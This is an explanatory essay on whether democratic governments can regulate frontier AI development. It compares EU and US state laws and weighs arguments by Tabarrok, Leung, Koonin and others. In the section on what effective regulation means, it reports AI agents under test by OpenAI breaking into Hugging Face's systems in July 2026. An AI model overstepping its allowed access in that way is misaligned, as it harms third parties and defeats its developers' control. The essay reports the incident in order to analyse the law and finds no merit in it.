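# Whether democratic governments can effectively regulate advanced AI development

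## What regulating AI development means and where the law stands

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2024 legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed the first laws on how they do it. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether democratic governments can regulate this work effectively. Some point out that elected governments have handled climate change badly, though it is slow and well studied, and expect them to do no better with AI, which moves faster. Others reply that the companies answer to even fewer people than a government does, so the public needs regulation despite its faults. Intermediate proposals divide the work of regulating between public authorities and private bodies.

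*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classifies these models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and have many applications.

The case that governments cannot regulate AI effectively uses several terms from political science and economics. An elected official's *political time horizon* is how far into the future he or she considers costs and benefits when making decisions. A short horizon discourages *policy investment*, which is adopting a policy that imposes costs now for larger benefits later. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide, such as the harm to strangers when a company releases an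 unsafe model. The *pacing problem* is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation shifts to favour the interests of the industry it regulates. A public body's *regulatory capacity* is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access to information it has to make and enforce rules.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. *Independent verification* means that an outside body, private or public, checks a developer's safety claims.

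### Rules on development and rules on use

Much of what is called AI regulation governs the use of AI rather than its development. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 deals with employers who rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In the European Union, chatbots must now identify themselves as machines and deepfakes must be labeled. These rules apply to whoever puts the AI to use, so a company could obey them all and still train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

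Rules on AI development bind the company that trains a model, regardless of what its customers later do with it. They may require a written safety plan, tests for dangerous capabilities, prompt reports of serious incidents to an authority, or outside audits. They may also let a government halt a model. The dispute over whether democratic governments can effectively regulate advanced AI development is about these rules.

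Lawmakers agree on some of these tools more than others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds that all nine call for developers to publish a safety plan, assess a model's risks and take measures to reduce them. Legislators disagree about compulsory outside audits. The power to halt has had the least success. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement.

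People who argue about whether regulation is "effective" often mean different things. They may mean that a legislature adopts rules, that the rules cover the dangerous activity, that an authority enforces them, or that developers change what they do as a result. Adopting rules achieves little without the other three.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's frontier AI law had been in force for half a year but did not cover the hack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both this law and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, considers the narrowing a mistake.

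It is harder to show that these laws change what developers do. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law, and that the major developers already do much of what these laws require. A developer might therefore comply fully without changing anything. The law would still be useful, because a company can drop a promise more easily than a legal duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency partly for this reason, and partly because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The weakness of this approach is that companies write the plans they are then legally required to follow, so a cautious legal department may respond by promising less.

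### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. It sorts models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations. According to CSIS, providers of general-purpose models above 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and to smaller models that the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, designates as dangerous enough. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

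The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and lesser harms within fifteen. The Code also calls for outside evaluation, except where a model resembles one already accepted as safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry representatives objected that this went further than the Act, while CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on risk mitigation, objected that companies should not evaluate their own models.

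The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Under Article 93 of the Act, those steps can include withdrawing or recalling a model, so the EU is the only jurisdiction described here with something close to a general power to halt. Article 101 caps a model provider's fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028.

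### Three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which compares the state laws, developers must maintain and publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

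SB 53 addresses catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Outside audits are optional. Legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before passage, so a developer need only disclose whether it used one. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. California has not settled how strictly it will apply the remaining provisions. A year after passage, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treated implementation as a series of choices the state was still making.

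New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She signed the amended final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Its thresholds match California's. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the framework must cover topics including risk assessments, release decisions, internal governance and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new model.

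New York's reporting rules are stricter than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, as published by Public.Law, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, even if its own investigation is unfinished. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it.

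New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). This is a register rather than a licence, because the statement gives names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section does not make filing conditional on the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The rule that large developers share the cost of DIGIT, the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that supervises them, may be more useful in practice.

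For more serious failures, such as not filing an incident report or breaking the company's own safety framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) section of the statute. Private citizens have no right to sue under the statute. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and that share falls as the company grows, unlike the EU's cap, which is set as a percentage.

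New York has at least prepared to enforce its law. DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit for AI cases. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the arrangement works, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will cover them only in anonymised, aggregated form.

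Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Like California's law, it requires companies to publish a safety framework and sets reporting periods of 15 days and 24 hours, but it adds compulsory independent audits of compliance. Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws required outside evaluation, but both states dropped the requirement. Illinois is therefore the first of the three to require independent verification, and its audits will show whether outside checks find anything that the companies' own reports leave out.

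The number of models these state laws cover is uncertain. Using estimates that the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which puts them in the EU's upper tier but below California's and New York's thresholds. The count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish the number of operations and others have to estimate it. Both Infobae and The Paypers name Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York, but none of the three models is Anthropic's.

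Even with a more accurate count, computing power would be only a stand-in for danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The EU addresses this problem by letting the AI Office designate models below the threshold. California's legislators considered and then abandoned a much weaker version, in which the attorney general would have proposed an extension for the legislature to approve. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that laws include a way to revise them or replace the metric.

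### No federal or British frontier law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. The federal government tests models before release under agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider scheme for pre-release access, which CSIS describes as voluntary. The accord on internal controls that AI executives signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. The government can also use older powers to restrict a particular model. In June 2026 it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Those controls applied to the use of finished models and set no general standard for development.

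Washington has put more effort into restraining the states. Federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called *preemption*, but this normally requires Congress to act or an agency to use authority that Congress has given it. The administration has tried to do this without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which some of those laws would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The California, New York and Illinois laws remain on the books.

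Congress had not filled the gap by 1 December 2026, four weeks after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the main AI effort in the post-election session was a push to limit chip exports through the annual defence bill. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier developers, was still under revision.

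The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute either, and the government has not put a bill before Parliament. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and it runs the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The Institute depends on developers' cooperation, because no statute entitles it to see a model before release. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which include a promise to publish safety frameworks. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that abandoned them would face no penalty under British law.

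## The case that governments should not lead

Some writers doubt that stronger laws on AI development would help. They argue that officials have little reason to care about the worst risks, that governments know too little about the technology, or that no government can control who builds it.

### Officials' incentives

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI could be dangerous. People could misuse it, and a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with human interests, could do harm without anyone's instruction. But he denies that either danger is a reason to give governments more influence over the technology. His main argument has four steps:

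1. Elected officials gain or lose by what happens within their country's borders and before their terms end.
2. Nearly all the cost of an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, falls outside those borders and after those terms.
3. Officials will therefore neglect existential risks, as they already neglect public debt and climate change.
4. Companies' incentives are also poor, but this justifies government involvement only if there is reason to believe that governments would improve them.

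Tabarrok thinks firms look further ahead than governments because the price of an asset reflects its future value.

In his second premise, Tabarrok confuses a share with an amount. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if a catastrophe killed everyone, some 96 per cent of the deaths would occur abroad. But everyone in the United States would die too, including the entire electorate. A president who expected this before the next election would have strong reason to prevent it. Borders therefore matter less than Tabarrok suggests. His argument works mainly if the catastrophe will come after today's officials have left office, or if they don't think it will come at all.

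He has some evidence that officials do not believe the warnings. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Seth Herd was more hopeful in his reply to the post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that few officials understand the argument for existential risk, and that those who came to understand it might act for their own sake and their children's.

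Tabarrok also argues that governments want AI for themselves. Governments raced one another to build nuclear weapons while holding back civilian nuclear power with strict regulation. He expects them to restrict private AI companies in the same way while buying autonomous weapons and using AI for propaganda and predictive policing. Regulation might then slow AI as a whole while giving its most dangerous uses a relative advantage. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the post, worried that some proposed regulation could lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of making AI systems safe when companies would have done it better, though he was unsure how likely this was.

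The nuclear example doesn't show that regulating companies makes an arms race worse, because governments would probably have built the weapons even if they had left civilian reactors alone. David Mathers made a similar point about AI in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Tabarrok's post. He wrote that a government can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so the fear of militarisation is no reason to oppose rules for companies. He added that companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, so rules that slow them would also slow military AI.

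Tabarrok next claims that governments favour small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. He cites a summary of a congressional hearing on AI at which one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. He expects copyright holders, drivers' unions and professional bodies to win protection from AI. He concedes that such rules would be less dangerous than misaligned weapons, but argues they would reduce the technology's benefits.

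AI safety campaigners could accept all of this and still want regulation, since they campaign to change what officials do. Tabarrok answers that even very successful campaigns can end up working against their own aims. His main example is the American environmental movement of the 1970s.

### The National Environmental Policy Act

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before deciding on it. A wind farm can fall under the Act if it stands on federal land or receives a federal grant. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for clean energy, describes three levels of review. A categorical exclusion takes days or weeks and covers types of action that normally have no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a fuller study of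 an action whose effects are unlikely to be significant or are unknown. An environmental impact statement, the longest review, is for actions with significant foreseeable effects.

Tabarrok argues that the Act now obstructs the clean energy that environmentalists want. He writes that it contains exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms.

He is right about oil and gas. In section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress created exclusions for five kinds of oil and gas activity. Capone and Ruple examine their environmental costs in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*. One exclusion covers work that disturbs less than five acres, if the total disturbance on the lease stays within 150 acres and an earlier review has analysed the site. The exclusions are presumptions that opponents can rebut, so they are not full exemptions.

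He is wrong about solar and wind. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion (CX) Determinations By CX* lists exclusions for both solar panels and wind turbines. The solar exclusion already existed when he wrote, since the Department's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2024) revised it eight days after his post. The same document revised an exclusion for rebuilding powerlines and added one for energy storage. But oil and gas do have firmer protection, because Congress wrote exclusions for them into law and only Congress can repeal those, while an agency can withdraw an exclusion it wrote itself.

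How much the Act slows wind and solar power is harder to establish. Zapatka and Landau analysed about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that 91 per cent were categorical exclusions, and that the pattern was the same for fossil fuels and low-carbon technologies. About 95 per cent of American solar capacity stands on private land and mostly needs no review. Adelman, who studied federal permitting of renewable energy in *Permitting Reform’s False Choice* (2024), reported in the trade publication Utility Dive that less than 5 per cent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 had needed a comprehensive review or an individual permit. *Renewable Energy and Environmental Protection Is Not an Either/Or*, a summary of his study by the environmental group NRDC, gives 3.9 per cent for wind and 3.2 per cent for solar.

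Mackenzie and Ruiz, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in 2023 that such percentages mislead. Agencies use exclusions for trivial actions such as paying staff, so counting them makes serious reviews look rare. They estimated that the average impact statement takes four and a half years and that opponents challenge between a quarter and a third of final statements in court. They also argued that the Act works as a tax on building new things. Oil and gas companies already have most of the infrastructure they need, while clean energy companies have yet to build most of theirs. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, also has a dedicated office for reviewing oil and gas leases but leaves geothermal projects to its most junior staff.

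Zapatka and Landau's figures are less open to the complaint about trivial actions because they cover only energy, but they still include administrative tasks and research grants. Adelman counted projects that companies had built, so his percentages leave out any that companies abandoned or never proposed because of the expected delay. The evidence fits a weaker version of Tabarrok's claim. Few wind and solar projects face a long review, but those that do are usually large, and the delay can be serious. Zapatka and Landau found that the median impact statement took 21 months for solar projects and 33 months for all low-carbon projects. They did not test whether the Act itself caused delays.

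Congress has since tried to shorten reviews. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 limits an assessment to one year and 75 pages, and an impact statement to two years and 150 pages, or three years and 300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. The median length of an energy-related impact statement fell from 260 pages to 212, according to Zapatka and Landau, who warn that the law may not be the cause. Thirty-five per cent of the statements completed since the Act still exceed 300 pages.

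The executive and the courts have gone further. In April 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded the rules that had applied to all agencies. Agencies now use separate sets of procedures, such as the Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026). In May 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, that judges must defer substantially to an agency's decisions about what to study. These changes make the Act less burdensome for all projects, so they help clean energy without removing the advantages that oil and gas have. The Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* describes bipartisan groups in Congress that are pressing for further changes to speed up approval of transmission lines, wind and solar.

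NEPA is a poor guide to the AI laws that legislatures have passed so far. Tabarrok warned that many proposals would require permits for AI models, as NEPA does for construction, but the California and New York laws require no permit to release a model. New York's law also doesn't let private citizens sue, and lawsuits are how NEPA became burdensome. According to Mackenzie and Ruiz, NEPA never defined how thorough a review must be, so courts gradually defined it through lawsuits. Agencies responded by writing documents meant to survive any challenge, and by 2020 the average impact statement ran to 1,626 pages with its appendices. NEPA would be a better guide to a law that required approval before release and let anyone challenge that approval in court.

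### Whether bad defaults make advocacy harmful

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter tlevin accepted much of Tabarrok's account of government but not his conclusion. The commenter argued that Tabarrok's post shows that governments will regulate AI badly by default, but that its title implies that campaigning for particular regulations does more harm than good.

Tabarrok replied that he had also given reasons why particular regulations backfire. Environmentalists, for example, got the specific legal powers they asked for, and other interests then used those powers for their own ends. He added that anyone who campaigns for one rule by persuading the public to fear AI also strengthens the case for many other measures, including nonsensical ones.

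Tabarrok's reply shows that advocacy can backfire, which tlevin had not denied. To show that it usually does, Tabarrok would need to compare NEPA with other regulations. Tlevin named several that succeeded: the Clean Air Act, the bans on leaded petrol and on chlorofluorocarbons (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting. Neither counted how often regulations succeed or fail, so the exchange does not settle how often advocacy backfires. Tlevin also pointed out that if careful advocates stay silent, other people will still campaign for bad rules.

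Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that narrow advocacy can succeed within a bad policy. He thought Germany's energy policy in the early 2000s had serious faults, including its restrictions on nuclear power, but that its spending on solar research benefited the whole world. People could push for that research without supporting the rest. Tabarrok called this fair but maintained that specific advocacy also carries risks. This concession reduces his argument to a warning to choose proposals carefully, which many supporters of regulation accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants developers to disclose what their internal systems can do, yet he recalled describing regulatory capture as the most likely outcome.

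### Leung's case for companies

Jade Leung, an AI policy researcher, reached a milder conclusion in a 2018 talk. She argued that states are ill-equipped to lead in the early stages of governing AI, that private AI laboratories are better placed to do so, and that self-interest can lead those laboratories to act for the public good. By governance she meant the norms, processes and institutions that steer many actors towards solving a shared problem, many of which are not laws.

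She granted that only states can pass laws and that they have an explicit duty to provide public goods. But a state's authority ends at its borders, while AI development is international. Laws are written as if technology were fixed, so they soon go out of date. Officials who don't understand where a technology is heading tend either to restrict it too early out of fear or to act too late and do too little. The laboratories avoid these problems because they see new results as they happen, employ the people who understand them, and already operate across many countries.

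Her third claim was that companies seeking profit still have reasons to use these advantages well. She argued that bad regulation is expensive, citing the blanket bans and export controls that had cost biotechnology companies money. A company that wants to avoid such rules has a reason to reduce the harms that would provoke them. Customers and employees also exert pressure, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced protests over their uses of AI. Finally, a company needs functioning markets and a stable society, so it has its own reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

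Companies had also governed themselves before. Firms that make synthetic DNA began screening orders for possible malicious use, and the practice became government policy a couple of years after most American firms had adopted it. Other companies developed strong encryption methods that later became American standards.

The argument about bad regulation depends on governments being able to regulate. A company will change its behaviour to head off a law only if it believes the legislature might pass one and an authority would enforce it. If states are as badly equipped as Leung argues in her first claim, this threat is weak, and laboratories lose one of their main reasons to restrain themselves. Their restraint then depends more on public pressure. Leung acknowledged in the discussion after the talk that such pressure sometimes fails, and that some companies care little about safety and get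 away with it.

She acknowledged that companies cannot pass laws and that monitoring whether they keep their promises often takes an outside organisation. She wanted companies to lead at first and others to follow, in a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable". When a questioner objected that AI laboratories are not democratic institutions, she replied that one might accept this in exchange for speed and better-designed rules. She said she did not know what the public could do if a laboratory went the wrong way.

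One reader of the transcript thought Leung had compared companies at their best with an outdated picture of regulation. A legislature can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, the reader wrote, or let companies choose their own methods as long as they can show they have taken suitable precautions. It can also make senior managers legally responsible. Slow lawmaking is less of a problem for this kind of regulation, though officials still need enough expertise to judge what a company shows them.

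Leung herself went on to work for a government. She was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), and then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. She held that post when the government announced, in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), that she would also advise the prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she played a leading role in setting up the Institute and would leave both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She would become the Institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her publications include *Frontier AI Regulation*,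 a paper on managing the risks of frontier models, according to GovAI's profile *Jade Leung*.

Her talk was about who should lead in the early stages, so none of this retracts what she said. But the Institute has given the British government some of the technical expertise that she said states lacked. The Institute still relies on the companies for access to unreleased models.

### Koonin's doubts about controlling development

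Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, doubts that control of AI development can work at all. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on how people use AI, which he considers workable and already under way, but objects to rules that try to limit how capable AI systems become worldwide. He gives three reasons.

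One argument against governments leading is that inspectors could not easily tell who is developing advanced AI. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs special materials and either enrichment plants or reactors, and satellites and inspectors can often find these. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but suppliers of synthetic DNA can flag dangerous sequences, and tests on animals or people may leave traces. Koonin argues that AI leaves no comparable sign. From outside, a data centre training a model with 70 billion parameters looks like one forecasting the weather. The methods are public, the chips are on sale, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

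Koonin argues that national self-interest would also undermine international AI agreements. Countries have repeatedly promised more than they delivered on greenhouse gases, and he expects them to do worse on AI because a country that holds back also gives up military power. In his view, democracies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could cheat undetected.

His third reason is that AI does too much good for restraint to last. Few people lose anything when a country gives up nuclear weapons, but limits on AI could mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reason to oppose them. Koonin notes public hostility to AI in the United States but says it is mostly directed at uses such as hiring and policing.

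The point about detection is much stronger for ordinary models than for frontier ones. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ and about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ at which the California and New York laws begin to apply. Training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold takes a far larger concentration of chips and power, and only a few companies have done it. Regulators enforcing a law aimed at the largest developers don't have to find Koonin's "bedroom" laboratory, although it could still produce something dangerous, especially as methods improve.

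Koonin also considers a proposal to supervise AI laboratories as examiners supervise banks, with officials in continuous contact with each company. He likes the idea but argues that an AI laboratory that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models for anyone to use, whereas a bank cannot operate without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Moving may achieve less than he suggests, because New York's registration rule applies to any large developer that deploys a frontier model in the state, wherever it is based, so a company that moved would escape the rule only by giving up its customers in New York. Publishing a model is a more serious problem, since no regulator can recall the copies.

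He concludes that governments should stop trying to prevent capable AI and instead prepare for it by protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, securing the weights of important models, and funding research into how neural networks work, which might eventually make inspection easier. He would limit international agreements to a few narrow dangers, such as AI that designs biological or chemical weapons and AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants the United States to stay at the frontier because he believes laboratories in a democracy are more open to scrutiny than their rivals elsewhere. Tabarrok, by contrast, sees governments' pursuit of a lead over their rivals as one of the main dangers.

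Although Koonin has doubts about regulation, he would require frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations, incidents and red-teaming results, the last of which come from testers trying to make a model misbehave. A government body could read these records in confidence. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require a company to reduce a risk before it becomes a public crisis, a power that California's law does not give the state. He opposes requiring official approval before a model's release and warns that record-keeping rules can turn into "compliance theater".

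## The reply that companies are no more accountable, and the proposals that follow

Tabarrok expects officials to neglect costs that fall abroad or after they leave office. In a comment on his LessWrong post, cousin_it asked why anyone would then leave existential risk to companies, which care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered with his point about asset prices, and gave the example of a farmer about to retire. The farmer looks after the soil even in his last season because a buyer would pay less for ruined land, whereas a representative near the end of a final term has nothing comparable to sell.

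Cousin_it thought this proved too much. If representatives followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder as soon as they took office, and there would be little point in electing them. Voters choose people to represent interests that last longer than a term.

### Where the farmer example fails

The farmer protects the soil because he owns it and because a buyer can see its condition. Suppose he also sprays a pesticide that poisons wells ten miles downstream. The buyer isn't buying the wells, so the damage doesn't lower the price of the farm unless a court might make its owner pay. Without that risk, the damage is an externality, and even a farmer who planned a century ahead would have no financial reason to protect his neighbours' water.

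An AI company's share price works in the same way. It gives the company a reason to protect whatever brings in future profit, such as its customers' trust and the secrecy of its models' weights. It gives the company much less reason to protect strangers from a pathogen that someone designed with its model. It gives almost no reason to prevent human extinction, because shares in a careful company and a reckless one would both be worthless if everybody died, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome. The company's executives may be careful because they would die too, but a president has the same motive.

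Economists disagree about whether stock markets make companies short-sighted. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, and some 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015) found that listed American companies invest less than similar private ones. But *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021), which used tax returns, found that listed companies invest more, especially in research. Steven Kaplan argued in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have called companies short-sighted for decades, and that American profits should have suffered by now if they were right.

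Cousin_it's claim that companies look no further than the next quarter is therefore too simple. AI developers in particular spend heavily on data centres that will take years to pay off. But such long-term planning supports Tabarrok's argument only for costs that a company will eventually bear itself.

### Damage larger than the company

Courts can make a company bear the cost of harming strangers by ordering it to pay compensation. The economist Steven Shavell described a limit to this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause is "judgment proof" for the part it cannot pay. It therefore has too little reason to take care or buy insurance, and too much reason to engage in the risky activity.

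In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1 trillion could gain $50 billion by releasing a model early, but the release would have a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion in damage.

- The expected loss to society is 1 per cent of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. This is four times the gain, so the company should wait.
- The company can lose at most what it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. This is a fifth of the gain, so the company goes ahead.

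In general, if *p* is the chance of the accident, *D* the damage and *W* the company's worth, the company goes ahead whenever its gain exceeds *p* × *W*, but going ahead benefits society only if the gain exceeds *p* × *D*. In the example, the company would take the risk for any gain between $10 billion and $200 billion, even though the expected damage is greater than the gain. Even a court that had perfect evidence and made no mistakes could not change this, because the company doesn't have enough money to compensate the victims in full.

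The fines in the new state laws would not change it either. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002 per cent of the $50 billion gain. Compulsory insurance can help where insurers can monitor how careful their customers are, but no insurer could pay $20 trillion. That leaves rules that apply before harm occurs, including the power to stop a release.

A government would have a better incentive than the company, though an imperfect one. If it counted only harm to its own citizens and the whole $50 billion went to its economy, it would block the release only if its citizens would suffer more than a quarter of the damage, which partly supports Tabarrok's point about borders. The government would also have to know that the risk was about 1 per cent, and nobody can currently measure that risk for a frontier model. Shavell's argument shows that the company's incentive is too weak,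 but it doesn't show that officials would estimate the risk any better.

### Who should decide

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI and runs the company Conjecture, thinks companies should not be the ones to answer society-wide questions about AI. *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to ‘oil companies’* (Pringle, 2024) reports his remarks at a conference in London. Leahy said that oil companies are not responsible for solving climate change, and that governments are responsible for stopping them from causing it, or at least for making them pay to clean up afterwards.

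The comparison with companies is a better argument about responsibility than about results. Tabarrok uses climate change as evidence that governments fail at this kind of task, and Leahy's remark doesn't answer him. Making companies pay afterwards also runs into Shavell's problem if the damage exceeds what they can pay. Leahy is right that no company can settle how much risk the public should bear, since the public has no say in choosing the company's directors. As another commenter under Tabarrok's post put it, elected governments have the most moral authority to take actions that affect everyone.

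Opinion polls suggest that voters want governments to use that authority. About three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin also reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

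Poll respondents can favour safety rules without giving anything up. Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the voter backlash in the November 2026 elections, so a politician who ignored AI might not have lost many votes. Still, the polls weaken the idea that regulation would impose the fears of a few campaigners on everyone else.

Companies and governments may also wait for each other to act. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers in Washington who believe the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem. Its main example is Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. The page dates from 2025, before the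 first American frontier AI laws took effect.

### Kokotajlo's proposals

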